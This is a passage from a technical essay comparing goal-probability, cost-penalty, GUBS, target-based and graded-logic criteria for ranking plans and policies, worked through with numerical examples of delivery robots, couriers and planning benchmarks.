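| 0.88 | 1.9 | Skips the second region, the hardest to visit |
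| 0.99 | 4.0 | Also stops early where a collision is likely |
| 1 | 5.7 | Stays at its starting point |

The last row has a probability of 1 because the revisions have removed the whole task. If an operator scores each row as its probability minus λ times its distance, the second row is better than the first when λ is below 0.27, the third becomes best below 0.05, and staying put is best only below 0.006. An operator with λ = 0.005 would consider staying put about as good as a 97 per cent chance of completing the task. In the right-hand part of such a trade-off, the probability therefore means little unless the distance is reported with it.

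### Cost among successful runs

In planning research, MAXPROB is the rule that maximises the probability of reaching a goal and ignores cost, so a high-cost success counts as much as a low-cost one.

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, propose ranking policies by their probability of reaching the goal and breaking ties by the lowest expected cost over successful runs. Cost alone cannot rank policies if every policy risks a dead end, a state from which the goal is unreachable, and a dead end is infinitely costly, because every policy then has an infinite expected cost. Their example is an ascent of Mount Everest, where the climbers may assign an infinite cost to losing their lives. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* also puts the probability of reaching the goal first, but includes failed runs in the expected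 cost.

For less drastic failures, Kolobov and colleagues put a finite penalty D on giving up. Someone who remembers on the day of a concert in another city that they have a ticket can hire a business jet or take a cheap flight with a risky connection. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight is reasonable.

The size of the dead-end penalty D determines how much risk a planner should take. In one example from Kolobov and colleagues, a sure way to the goal costs 3, and a risky way costs 1 but leads to a dead end half the time. The risky way has expected cost 1 + 0.5D, so the two tie at D = 4, and any larger penalty favours the sure way. Kolobov and colleagues prove that every model has a threshold above which the penalty rule gives the same policies as strict priority for the goal. In their experiments on two standard planning domains, D = 500 was always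 large enough, and the computation was at least ten times faster than under strict priority. But the threshold depends on the model. If the only way to a goal costs 600 and never fails, a planner with D = 500 gives up at once.

A penalty can also favour a policy that is both riskier and slower. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, compare a safe policy that always reaches the goal at cost 20 with a risky one that reaches it with probability 0.4 at cost 25. Its failures happen early, after a cost of 5, and incur a penalty of 10. The risky policy's expected cost is therefore 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 15 = 19, which is lower than the safe policy's 20.

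### GUBS

Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, object to both approaches. Strict priority for the goal can accept an arbitrarily large cost for an arbitrarily small gain in probability, and no single penalty is suitable for all models. Their criterion, whose name stands for "goals with utility-based semantics", is an expected utility. A run with total cost C has utility

u(C) + K if it reaches the goal, and u(C) otherwise

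The function u decreases as the cost rises but stays between two limits, and K is a constant bonus for reaching the goal. If K is larger than the distance R between the limits, every successful run is better than every failed run, and among successful runs, those with lower cost are better.

An ordering of single runs does not settle how much risk to accept, so Freire and Delgado derive a bound. Let policy A reach the goal with probability p and policy B with a smaller probability p′. The bound comes from the case that is worst for A and best for B, in which all of A's runs have the highest possible cost, all of B's successes are free and all of B's failures have the highest cost. Even then, B can have the higher expected utility only if

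p′ / p > K / (K + R)

The right-hand side is the indifference probability in a standard gamble. On a scale where the most expensive failure has utility 0 and a free success has utility 1, the most expensive success has utility K/(K + R). If an operator considers that success as good as an 80 per cent chance of a free success and a 20 per cent chance of the most expensive failure, they should set K to 4R.

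Suppose that A reaches the goal with probability 0.90 at cost 1,000 and B with probability 0.89 at cost 1. The tie-breaking rule chooses A. With R = 1, GUBS also guarantees that A is preferred when K is more than 89, whatever the two costs are, since 0.89/0.90 equals 89/90. With a smaller K, the costs matter. If u(C) is e^(−0.1C), then u is about 0.905 for a success at cost 1 and almost 0 for a success at cost 1,000. If failed runs accumulate cost forever, the expected utilities are about 0.9K for A and 0.89 × (0.905 + K) for B, so B is better when K is below about 80.

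The guarantee is weak when K is small. With K = R, every success is still better than every failure, but an optimal policy may fail up to half the time even though another policy is certain to succeed.

Freire and Delgado tested the criterion on a problem in which a person has to cross a river with a waterfall at one end and a bridge at the other. The person starts near the waterfall and can swim across from any point on the bank. Each time the swimmer tries to move, the current carries them downstream with probability 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, depending on the version. Crossing by the bridge takes 201 steps and always succeeds, so MAXPROB and the tie-breaking rule choose it in every version. With K = 1 and u(C) = e^(−0.1C), GUBS chose the bridge only in the strongest current. In the other two versions the person swam, and the probability of reaching the other side stayed above 0.96.

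In the strongest current, GUBS gave a lower probability of success for the same cost than a penalty or a discount on later costs did. Freire and Delgado attribute this to a risk-averse utility, but e^(−0.1C) is convex in the cost C and so favours gambles. An even chance of a cost of 0 or 20 has expected utility 0.57, while a certain cost of 10 has 0.37. The trade-off improved when they replaced 0.1 with smaller numbers, which make the function closer to a straight line over these costs.

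Later work on GUBS turned the bound into a general property. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*, Crispino, Freire and Delgado define a criterion as having α-strong priority if it never prefers a policy whose probability of success is less than α times another's. In their example, someone at home at 11 in the morning has to be at the airport by 11 at night. Leaving now succeeds with probability 0.999, and leaving in two hours succeeds with probability 0.998. Strict priority always requires leaving now. With α = 0.998, either departure can be best, depending on the cost of waiting at the airport, but staying at home cannot. Under GUBS, this α corresponds to K = 499R. They know of only one other criterion that offers the guarantee for every α. The other trade-off rules in the literature, including the finite penalty, offer it only for α = 0.

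Roche and colleagues (2026) object that failed runs still contribute their cost under GUBS. If a firefighting drone crashes after ten seconds, they argue, those ten seconds are of no value to anyone. They let the operator set a minimum probability of success and minimise the average cost of the successful runs alone. This removes the incentive to fail early, but it can create an incentive to abandon slow runs. Suppose a drone needs 10 minutes with probability 0.9 and 60 minutes otherwise. If it always finishes, the average is 15 minutes. If it gives up on the slow runs, the average over successes is 10 minutes, and it still meets a minimum success probability of 0.9. Giving up is right only if the operator considers an hour-long flight no better than a failure.

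### Strict priority and the continuity axiom

Giving one kind of harm strict priority over everything else violates continuity, as does breaking ties by cost or delivery time. Shakerinava and colleagues work out what replaces the single utility in this case. They assume an axiom called Safety First, which says that any lottery with a positive chance of one designated unsafe outcome is worse than every lottery without it. Completeness, transitivity and independence still hold for all lotteries, and continuity holds among the safe ones.

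They prove that Hausner's list of utilities then needs only two numbers. A safe outcome has the pair (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome has the pair (−1, 0). The expected value of the first number is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. The second number matters only when the options being compared have the same probability of the unsafe outcome.

For runs that unfold step by step, the pair follows a recursion. Let the rest of a run have the pair (v₁, v₂). An ordinary event with reward r in front of it changes the pair to

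(v₁, (1 + v₁) × r + γ × v₂)

where γ is a positive factor that belongs to the event. Since v₁ is minus the chance of an unsafe ending, 1 + v₁ is the chance that the rest of the run stays safe, and the reward counts only to that extent. An unsafe event is terminal and resets the pair to (−1, 0) whatever follows, so strict priority does not cure the indifference after a violation.

Shakerinava and colleagues also show that, if the discount factors are below 1, a single policy without memory or randomness is best from every starting state. The same is true of ordinary decision processes, but it can fail when a designer minimises cost subject to a limit on risk, because such limits violate independence as well as continuity.

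Under the axiom, if an injury is the unsafe outcome, the delivery robot's short route beats the long one for every value of m, which is the answer most people want. But a short route with a one-in-a-billion chance of an injury would also be worse than never leaving the bay. Shakerinava and colleagues say that such an ordering is appropriate only when objectives cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice, and that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. Kolobov and colleagues' penalty threshold is an example of this.

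### The case for two values

There are several arguments for keeping the pass/fail score despite these examples. Haddawy and Hanks point out that goals are easier to communicate than utility functions and define success concisely. A planning program can also work backwards from a goal formula by matching it against the effects of actions. A program that can only test which of two complete outcomes is better has to generate whole plans and compare them.

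The score is also easy to audit. A satisfaction probability of 0.95 means that about 950 of every 1,000 runs should satisfy the specification, and anyone with the logs can count them. The short route's expected utility of 0.99, with m = 0.8, doesn't correspond to such a frequency, so an auditor needs to know who chose m and why in order to check it.

People under pressure can also adjust numbers such as m, K and D. A manager who prefers the short route can raise m from 0.7 to 0.85 without changing the robot, and one who wants faster deliveries can lower K until a cheaper, riskier policy ranks highest. Under the pass/fail score, no saving of time or money makes up for a lower probability of success. Changing that requires rewriting the formula, which colleagues are more likely to notice.

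That protection applies to the formula as a whole, not to each harm it mentions. The pass/fail score already trades injuries for scrapes one to one, which is why it ranks the long route higher. An operator who wants to keep the simple score can check this ranking without knowing the exact value of m, because the ranking is wrong if an injury is clearly more than five times as bad as a scrape. In that case, the operator can narrow the formula to "never injure anyone", which the short route satisfies with probability 1 and the long route with probability 0.99. A robot that stays in its bay also satisfies this formula with probability 1, so the operator has to add the delivery as a separate requirement.

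## Uncertain requirements and graded utilities

Suppose that the courier's parcel has to catch a train, and that the train is equally likely to leave at any moment between 10 and 50 minutes from now. A delivery that takes t minutes then catches it with probability

u(t) = (50 − t) / 40

for t between 10 and 50. A faster delivery always catches the train and a slower one never does. The courier has to choose a route without knowing when the train will leave:

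| Route | Delivery time in minutes | Chance of catching the train |
|---|---|---|
| Ring road | always 31 | 0.475 |
| Ferry | 10 with probability 0.1, otherwise 300 | 0.1 |
| Canal road | always 29 | 0.525 |
| Tunnel | 11 with probability 0.95, otherwise 31 | 0.95 |

With a fixed limit of 30 minutes, the canal road was the best choice and the ferry beat the ring road. Now the tunnel comes first and the ferry last. Each score is still the probability of meeting a pass/fail requirement, but it is also the expected value of u, which falls gradually with the delivery time. Write T for the delivery time and D for the deadline. If the two are independent,

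P(T ≤ D) = Σ P(T = t) × P(D ≥ t)

= Σ P(T = t) × u(t) = E[u(T)]

where the sums run over the possible delivery times. The first line uses independence, and the second uses the fact that u(t) is the probability that the deadline is t or later.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, showed that the converse also holds. If a bounded utility U over amounts of money rises with the amount and takes the higher value wherever it jumps, then, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it has all the properties of a distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is at most x. So there is a random benchmark V, independent of the lotteries, with P(V ≤ x) = U(x), and the expected utility of a lottery is the probability that its outcome is at least V.

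The same construction works for traces. If we draw a number R uniformly between 0 and 1 and require a trace to have utility at least R, a trace with utility 0.7 meets the requirement with probability 0.7. For example, an operator who assigns utility 0.8 to scraping a wall scores the robot's routes as if the requirement were "never injure anyone" with probability 0.8 and the full formula with probability 0.2.

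Every bounded utility is the probability of meeting some random requirement, so scoring policies by the probability of satisfaction restricts the utility only if the requirement is fixed in advance. All the probability is then on one benchmark, and the utility has to jump from 0 to 1 there.

If the random requirement is φ₁ with probability w₁, φ₂ with probability w₂ and so on, a policy's score is the average of its probabilities of satisfying each requirement, weighted by w₁, w₂ and so on. A model checker can compute each probability separately for a given policy. But the best policy must maximise the weighted sum, and it cannot depend on which requirement comes up. A courier who could phone the station first would take the ferry if the train left within 11 minutes, the tunnel if it left between 11 and 29 minutes, and the canal road otherwise. This would raise the chance of success from 0.95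 to 0.955.

The theorem requires a bounded utility. If utility fell by the same amount for every minute of delay, without limit, the deadline would have to be equally likely to fall anywhere on an infinite line, and no probability distribution has this property. Castagnoli and Li Calzi treat such utilities as shorthand for a distribution over a bounded range of realistic outcomes.

### Risk aversion as a low benchmark

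The benchmark can be less concrete than a train. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that it could be a threshold the person does not know exactly, the result of declining the whole choice and doing something else, or what someone in that person's position can fairly expect. None of these readings completely convinces them, but they find all of them more illuminating than the usual intuitions about utility.

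The benchmark also gives a reason for risk aversion, because a concave utility, read as a distribution function, makes low benchmarks more likely than high ones. The earlier choice was between 4.5 million dollars for certain and an even chance of 10 million or nothing. If the benchmark is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10 million, the sure amount scores 0.45 and the gamble 0.5. If the utility of x million is instead the square root of x/10, the benchmark has an even chance of lying below 2.5 million. The sure amount then scores 0.67, and the gamble still scores 0.5.

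Castagnoli and Li Calzi call such a benchmark pessimistic and compare the risk-averse person to a believer in Murphy's Law. "Pessimistic" fits if the benchmark is what the person would get by walking away. If it is a target, a low one is easy to reach, so a risk-averse person is someone who probably needs little. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, call the same shape "conservative", which suits both cases.

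Bordley and LiCalzi also consider a target that most probably lies close to what the person already has. The target's distribution function is S-shaped, so the person avoids risk over gains and seeks it over losses, as in prospect theory. If large targets are more spread out than small ones, the function is steeper for losses than for gains, also as in prospect theory.

Uncertainty about the target usually grows with distance in time. Suppose the train's departure time is normally distributed with a mean of 30 minutes from now and a standard deviation of 3 minutes. A delivery in 27 minutes then succeeds with probability 0.84. If the timetable may drift by next year, raising the standard deviation to 5 minutes, the same delivery succeeds with probability 0.73. Bordley and LiCalzi conclude that a person's present utility function can be a biased estimate of their future one, even if they expect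 no change on average.

### Dependence between the run and the requirement

The formula P(T ≤ D) still makes sense when the delivery time and the deadline depend on each other, but it is no longer an expected utility of the delivery time. Suppose the train leaves after 30 minutes on dry days and after 50 minutes on wet days, and half of all days are wet. A towpath takes 20 minutes when dry and 40 when wet. A path through the park takes 40 minutes on dry days, when it is crowded, and 20 on wet days. Both routes take 20 or 40 minutes with equal probability, so they have the same expected utility under any utility function of the delivery time. But a delivery by the towpath always reaches the train in time, while one through the park does so only half the time.

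The engineer can fix this by adding the train to the model. "Not departed until delivered" is then a single fixed formula, satisfied with probability 1 on the towpath and 0.5 on the park path. The faulty assumption was that the delivery time describes everything that matters.

Bordley and LiCalzi give a similar case from finance, where an investor's target for a nominal return should be higher when inflation is high. The investor can set one target for each level of inflation and average the chances of meeting them. Converting returns and target into real terms can also restore independence. They also discuss people who adapt their target to the option in front of them. If the target moves halfway from its original value to the outcome on offer, the outcome meets the new target exactly when it meets the original one.

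Other kinds of dependence change the theory. Castagnoli and Li Calzi let the benchmark vary with the lottery and recover the alternative to expected utility that Mark Machina published in 1982. Machina explained several common violations of the independence axiom with an assumption about how risk aversion changes between lotteries. In terms of benchmarks, the assumption is that a person expects less from the benchmark as the lottery becomes more attractive. Castagnoli and Li Calzi consider this version easier to grasp, but they offer no experiment to show that people revise benchmarks in this way.

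### Axioms for uncertain targets

The 1996 theorem takes the probabilities of the lotteries as given. Bordley and LiCalzi prove the corresponding result for Savage's theory, in which the probabilities come from the person's own preferences. Savage's axioms imply that the person maximises expected utility and, equivalently, the probability of meeting an uncertain target. No pattern of choices can show which one the person is maximising, so Bordley and LiCalzi regard the choice between the two descriptions as a matter of convenience.

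They see practical advantages in targets. An analyst who measures utility with a standard gamble obtains a probability, such as the 0.8 at which an operator is indifferent between a certain scrape and the gamble. Decision theorists call this a preference probability and distinguish it from real probabilities because no observable event has that probability. With a target, meeting the target is such an event. An analyst can also ask people to draw how likely different targets are, instead of asking how much each further unit is worth to them.

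An engineer can observe such an event only if it exists outside the theory. Station records show how often the train leaves after 29 minutes, but no random event determines whether a scrape counts as a failure, so the 0.8 remains a judgement about harm.

Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, study preferences when the benchmark may depend on the same events as the options. In their example, Julia chooses investments to get the best chance of meeting her needs in retirement. Her needs depend on her health, while the investments depend on the economy. Savage would have included her health in the description of the world, but Julia would then have to rank imaginary investments that pay according to her health. Castagnoli and LiCalzi instead derive the benchmark from her preferences among investments that depend on the economy alone.

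The key axiom is Savage's sure-thing principle. If two options have the same results under some event, a person's preference between them must not depend on what those results are. Suppose that at least three states of the world matter to the person, and that the person's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous and strictly favour better outcomes. These preferences satisfy the principle exactly when the person ranks options by the probability of reaching some benchmark, which may be correlated with the options.

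Expected utility requires a stronger axiom, tradeoff consistency. If the preferences imply that two improvements have equal value under one event, the improvements must also have equal value under any other event. The example of the train that waits in the rain violates this condition. On dry days, cutting the delivery time from 40 to 20 minutes is enough to catch the train, while cutting it from 60 to 40 is worthless. On wet days the reverse is true. If tradeoff consistency replaces the sure-thing principle, the benchmark is independent of the options and the score is an expected utility.

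### Fixed targets for delegated decisions

Organisations prefer fixed targets because managers can monitor them easily. In *Utility Probability Duality* (2003), Abbas and Matheson introduce the aspiration equivalent of a lottery, which is the fixed target that the lottery reaches with a probability equal to its expected utility. In *Normative target-based decision making* (2005), they show that it can be used to choose between lotteries in a way that agrees with expected utility, and they recommend it as a target that executives can set for managers.

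In the courier example, the tunnel scores 0.95 with the random deadline. A fixed deadline of 20 minutes gives it the same score, and a courier maximizing the chance of meeting that deadline takes the tunnel. A fixed deadline of 30 minutes also gives the tunnel 0.95 but gives the canal road 1, so the courier takes the canal road. If the tunnel closes, a courier with the 20-minute deadline takes the ferry, which has a 0.1 chance of arriving in time, even though the canal road is the best remaining route under the random deadline. The executive therefore has to know the options to set the target, and has to reset it when they change.

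*Aspirational Preferences and Their Representation by Risk Measures* generalises the idea to a family of targets. Each level has a target and a risk measure, and the person picks the option that reaches the highest level at which the risk is acceptable. Expected utility is a special case.

### Geometric deadlines

Suppose that each unit of cost brings a fixed probability, 1 − γ, that the deadline passes. The chance that it has not yet passed after a total cost C is

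u(C) = γ^C

This is an exponential utility, and the deadline has a geometric distribution. The utility in Freire and Delgado's river experiment, e^(−0.1C), has this form with γ ≈ 0.905.

Like that utility, a geometric deadline favours a gamble on cost over a sure cost with the same mean. With γ = 0.9, a sure cost of 10 scores 0.35, while an even chance of 0 or 20 scores 0.56, the same as a sure cost of about 5.5. This is because a run that has already cost 10 has probably missed the deadline, so a further 10 units lower the score less than the first 10.

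Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Utility-Based Planning*, used this connection to turn planning with costs into planning for the highest probability of reaching a goal. Their method, which also appears in their 1994 conference paper, replaces costs with a risk of failure. For an action with cost c, it multiplies the probability of each usual outcome by γ^c and assigns the remaining probability to a dead state from which the goal is unreachable. The probability of reaching the goal in the new model equals the expected utility in the old one, so a planner that maximises the first also maximises the second.

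One of their test problems has a gripper that moves blocks. A move takes a minute and succeeds with probability 0.1, and otherwise the block falls on the table. With γ = 0.5, the new model has the move succeed with probability 0.05, drop the block with probability 0.45 and end in the dead state with probability 0.5. Painting a block takes three minutes and always works. A plan that reaches the goal by painting takes exactly six minutes. Another plan takes 19.3 minutes on average but can finish in three minutes. The six-minute plan is best if γ is above about 0.39, and the riskier plan is better below that.

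Koenig and Simmons motivate their approach with a robot competition in which second place is as bad as last. The robot has to beat its fastest rival, whose time the designer does not know, so the deadline is random. The rival's finishing time need not have a geometric distribution, though, and Koenig and Simmons choose an exponential utility because it makes planning easier.

A geometric deadline is convenient because a past cost of a multiplies the score of every option by γ^a and leaves their order unchanged. Under other utilities, past costs can matter. Koenig and Simmons give the example of an agent whose utility is minus the square root of its total cost, choosing between a sure cost of 0.48 and an even chance of 0.10 or 1.00. The agent takes the gamble if it has already spent 0.10 and the sure cost if it has spent 1.00. A planner must therefore track past spending, as it does with a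 fixed budget.

The best plan under a geometric deadline may have some chance of never reaching the goal, even when another plan always reaches it. Suppose that one action reaches the goal in one time step with probability 0.5 and otherwise never reaches it, while another always reaches it in three. With γ = 0.5, the risky action meets the deadline with probability 0.25 and the safe one with probability 0.125. The safe action is better once γ exceeds about 0.71. Koenig and Simmons consider this consistent with utility theory, and a competitor in a race might well accept the risk. For a delivery service, it is a reason to check γ against actual deadlines.

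### Graded temporal logic

Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014) define LTL[F] in *Formally Reasoning About Quality*. It is an extension of LTL whose formulas give each trace a value between 0 and 1. F is a set of functions that the designer can apply to the values of subformulas, such as one that multiplies a value by a constant or one that takes a weighted average of two values. "And" becomes the smaller of two values, "or" the larger, and "always" the smallest value along the trace.

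*High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments* (Almagor and Kupferman, 2016) gives the example of a system that should grant each request immediately and hold the grant for a second step. The immediate grant has weight 2/3 and the grant at the next step has weight 1/3. A trace has value 1 if every request gets both. Otherwise, it has value 2/3 if every request gets the immediate grant, and 1/3 if every request gets a grant but some get only the late one.

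This value is the probability that the trace satisfies a requirement chosen uniformly at random from three: every request gets some grant, every request gets an immediate grant, or every request gets both. A trace of value 2/3 satisfies the first two. If a policy satisfies the three requirements with probabilities 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, its expected value is the average of these probabilities, 0.83.

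The same reading works for every LTL[F] formula, because it can take only finitely many values. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) gives a bound for the version on finite traces, at most 2 to the power of the formula's length. If the possible values above 0 are v₁ < v₂ < … and φₖ is the statement that the trace has value vₖ or more, then

E[value] = Σ (vₖ − vₖ₋₁) × P(π ⊨ φₖ), with v₀ = 0

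Almagor and Kupferman's algorithm works similarly. It builds automata for the different values, combines them into a Markov decision process, and finds the policy with the highest expected value. They prove that some finite-memory controller always attains this maximum and that finding one is no harder, in terms of complexity class, than building a controller for an ordinary LTL formula.

In their battery example, a device runs for k steps, and each step is a charging station with probability p. Replacing the battery at step t has value t/k, since an early replacement wastes charge, and never replacing it has value 0. If the required life is equally likely to be any number of steps from 1 to k, t/k is the probability that the battery lasts long enough. Suppose k is 20 and p is 0.5. A controller that optimizes for the worst case replaces the battery at the first station, which guarantees a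 value of 0.05 and gives an average of 0.10. The controller with the highest expected value waits until step 17 and replaces the battery at the first station from then on. Its average is 0.83, but with probability 1/16 it reaches no station and gets 0.

The expected value is only as meaningful as the weights. Giving an immediate but short grant the value 2/3 commits the designer to being indifferent between getting that grant for certain and taking a gamble with a 2/3 chance of full service and a 1/3 chance of none. A designer who meant only that short grants rank between the other two could have chosen 0.5 or 0.9 instead, which would produce different policies.

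LTL[F] cannot express a geometric deadline, because the deadline's utility takes infinitely many values and an LTL[F] formula takes only finitely many. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman define a separate logic with a discounted "until". With exponential discounting, "eventually delivered" has value γ^t if delivery comes at step t. They show that it is decidable whether every trace of a system has a value above a given threshold, but that this becomes undecidable if the logic also has weighted averages.

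### Graded formulas as rewards

Recent work uses graded logics to define rewards for reinforcement learning. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) translates formulas on finite traces into monitors, which are machines that read a run and output a reward at every step. The basic facts in these formulas also have degrees. In a task where a cart has to balance a pole, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls linearly to 0 as the pole's angle reaches 0.209 radians. The monitor tracks the running minimum for "always" or the running maximum for "eventually", and outputs the formula's current value as the reward.

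They compared these monitors with pass/fail monitors and with the environments' own reward functions in 12 simulated tasks, and measured how much of the task the agent completed on average over training. The graded monitor did better than the pass/fail one in 11 tasks. The gap was largest in Acrobot, where an agent swings up a two-link arm, with 95 per cent completion against 5. The exception was Frozen Lake, a small grid world, where the pass/fail monitor reached 62 per cent and the graded one 59. The environments' own rewards were best in nine tasks. The completion measure probably favours the graded monitor, because it gives partial credit and, in the pole task, averages the same graded facts that the monitor uses.

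An agent that learns from such a monitor collects the formula's value at every step, so it does not necessarily maximise the formula's expected value. Suppose the formula is "eventually at the goal" and a run has ten steps. One policy gets partway at once and stays there, with a value of 0.6 throughout. Another has a value of 0 for five steps and then reaches the goal. Without discounting, the first policy collects 6 and the second 5, although the finished traces have values of 0.6 and 1. Cloete and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on robot arms by using a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. Giving the graded value as a reward only at the end of the run would also avoid it, but the agent would then get no feedback along the way.

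## Several requirements and repeated runs

Suppose a hospital robot carries a blood sample and a request form to the laboratory, and each arrives with probability 0.9. The operator could score the robot's policy by the probability that both arrive, or by the sum of the two probabilities, 1.8, which is the expected number of requirements that hold.

The individual probabilities fix the sum but not the joint probability, which also depends on how the two failures are correlated:

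| | Both arrive | At least one arrives | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures always coincide | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Failures are independent | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1.8 |
| Failures never coincide | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |

If failures never coincide, the robot loses the sample on 10 per cent of runs and the form on another 10 per cent, so both arrive on only 80 per cent.

An operator who maximises the probability that both arrive therefore prefers failures that coincide. An operator who maximises the probability that at least one arrives prefers failures that don't, and an operator who adds the probabilities is indifferent. The right score depends on the task. The laboratory can't test a sample without its form, so the joint probability is the natural choice here. If the robot carries two samples from the same patient and the laboratory needs only one, the operator should use the probability that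 at least one arrives. If the robot carries parcels for two unrelated people, the sum is the expected number of people who get their parcel.

The probability of satisfying both requirements is the satisfaction probability of the single formula φ₁ ∧ φ₂, so it is still the expected value of a two-valued utility. Half the sum of the two separate satisfaction probabilities is the probability of satisfying a requirement chosen from the two by a fair coin flip.

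Other utilities lie between these cases. Let a run have utility 1 if both requirements hold, 0 if neither holds, a if only φ₁ holds and b if only φ₂ holds. If the requirements have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and both hold with probability j, only φ₁ holds with probability p₁ − j and only φ₂ with probability p₂ − j. The expected utility is therefore

a × p₁ + b × p₂ + (1 − a − b) × j

When a + b is less than 1, the operator prefers failures that coincide, and when it is more than 1, failures that don't.

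### Correlation aversion

Economists study the same question with wealth and health in place of the two requirements. Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger (2006), in *A Good Sign for Multivariate Risk Taking*, call a person correlation averse if they always prefer an even chance of losing some wealth or losing some health to an even chance of losing both or neither. They credit de Finetti with the idea and Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, with introducing it to economics. Richard showed that a person whose utility is a sum of one term per attribute is not correlation averse.

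For a smooth utility function, Eeckhoudt and colleagues prove that correlation aversion is equivalent to the cross-derivative never being positive, which means extra wealth is worth no more to a healthy person than to a sick one. A pass/fail utility has no derivatives, but *A Note on Multivariate Risk and Separable Utility Functions* extends Richard's results to quite arbitrary utility functions. The gambles can also be compared directly. An even chance of "only φ₁" or "only φ₂" has expected utility (a + b)/2, and an even chance of "both" or "neither" has expected utility 1/2, so the operator is correlation averse when a + b exceeds 1.

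Two operators can thus rank policies the same way for each requirement alone and still disagree about the pair. Eeckhoudt and colleagues do not claim that either attitude is more rational. One ill person may value money less because they are too ill to enjoy it, while another may value it more because it pays for care. Eeckhoudt and colleagues cite two studies of workplace injuries by Viscusi and Evans. The data in one implied a positive cross-derivative, while in the other, which covered only minor injuries, it was almost always negative.

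### A hundred runs

Correlation matters even more when one requirement applies to many runs. Suppose a robot makes 100 deliveries a day. Under policy A, each delivery fails independently with probability 0.01. Under policy B, the robot loads a map every morning. With probability 0.02, the map is wrong and every delivery that day fails.

| Score | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a given delivery succeeds | 0.99 | 0.98 |
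| Expected number of failures | 1 | 2 |
| Probability that all 100 succeed | 0.366 | 0.98 |
| Probability of at most two failures | 0.921 | 0.98 |
| Probability of at most three failures | 0.982 | 0.98 |

A designer who writes the formula for a single delivery chooses A, while one who requires every delivery in a day to succeed chooses B. A designer who allows up to two failures a day still chooses B, but one who allows three chooses A. The length of the run and the number of failures allowed are therefore part of the operator's preferences.

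Correlation also makes the scores harder to audit. About 63 days in 100 have at least one failure under policy A, but only 2 in 100 do under policy B. An auditor who checks one day of each will probably conclude that B is more reliable, although B fails twice as often in the long run.

On the other hand, a common fault is easier to notice. If the operator can reload the map after the first failed delivery, policy B's expected number of failures drops from 2 to 0.02, and B becomes better than A on both scores. A model that treats the 100 deliveries as fixed in advance leaves out this chance to intervene.

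### Equity and catastrophes

When failures are deaths, a preference about how they are correlated is a moral question. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, considers people who, other things being equal, want to balance the risks that individuals bear. He shows that any utility function over the number of deaths that reflects this preference must be risk-prone.

The case of two people shows why. Suppose that one option kills one of them for certain and leaves the other safe, while another option exposes each to an independent risk of 0.5. Both options have one expected death, so the expected number of deaths does not favour the balanced option. Under the balanced option, nobody dies with probability 1/4, one person dies with probability 1/2 and both die with probability 1/4. If u(n) is the utility of n deaths, someone who prefers it must have

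¼ × u(0) + ½ × u(1) + ¼ × u(2) > u(1)

which means that the average of u(0) and u(2) is higher than u(1). This is a taste for gambles on the number of deaths. Someone who is averse to catastrophes has the opposite taste, and Keeney shows that the two attitudes conflict.

Maximizing the probability that all runs succeed is risk-prone in the same way. The utility is 1 for no failures and 0 otherwise, so a gamble between no failures and two is better than one failure for certain. Maximizing the probability that at least one run succeeds is catastrophe-averse, since the utility stays at 1 unless every run fails. Maximizing the expected number of successes is risk-neutral.

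Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked people to compare the certain loss of one unidentified life in a population of N with an independent risk of 1/N for each person. Most answers showed aversion to catastrophe. But since nobody knows who will die, each person may face a risk of 1/N under both options. The answers therefore reflect attitudes to the spread in the total number of deaths, and the same people might still object to placing the whole risk on one named person.

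A utility that depends only on the number of deaths cannot distinguish these cases. It also ignores who benefits. Keeney raises this concern in *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, discussing projects such as power plants that can put a small group at risk for the benefit of others. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, Keeney and Winkler (1985) separate fairness in the risks people face beforehand from fairness in the resulting deaths, and include both in a vNM utility along with the loss of life.

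The delivery robot's operator should therefore first decide whether it matters which deliveries fail. If each customer matters equally and bears only their own loss, the expected number of failures is enough to compare the policies. If a day with 100 failures would close the hospital, the operator needs a requirement about the whole day, such as "at most ten failures". Policy A almost always meets this requirement, and policy B violates it with probability 0.02.

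### Multi-objective model checking

A designer who does not want to combine the requirements in advance can use a model checker to compute every combination of probabilities that some policy achieves. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) motivates this with the example of a server that should eventually answer every request from each of two clients. Raising the probability for one client may lower it for the other.

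Their smallest example is a choice among three actions, where the aim is to reach two different goals:

| Action | Reaches goal 1 | Reaches goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.6 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| a₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Choosing between two policies at random gives a weighted average of their pairs of probabilities, so the set of achievable pairs is convex, meaning it contains every point on the line segment between any two of its points. A fair coin toss between a₁ and a₃ yields (0.55, 0.25). This meets a requirement of at least 0.55 for goal 1 and at least 0.25 for goal 2, which no single action can meet.

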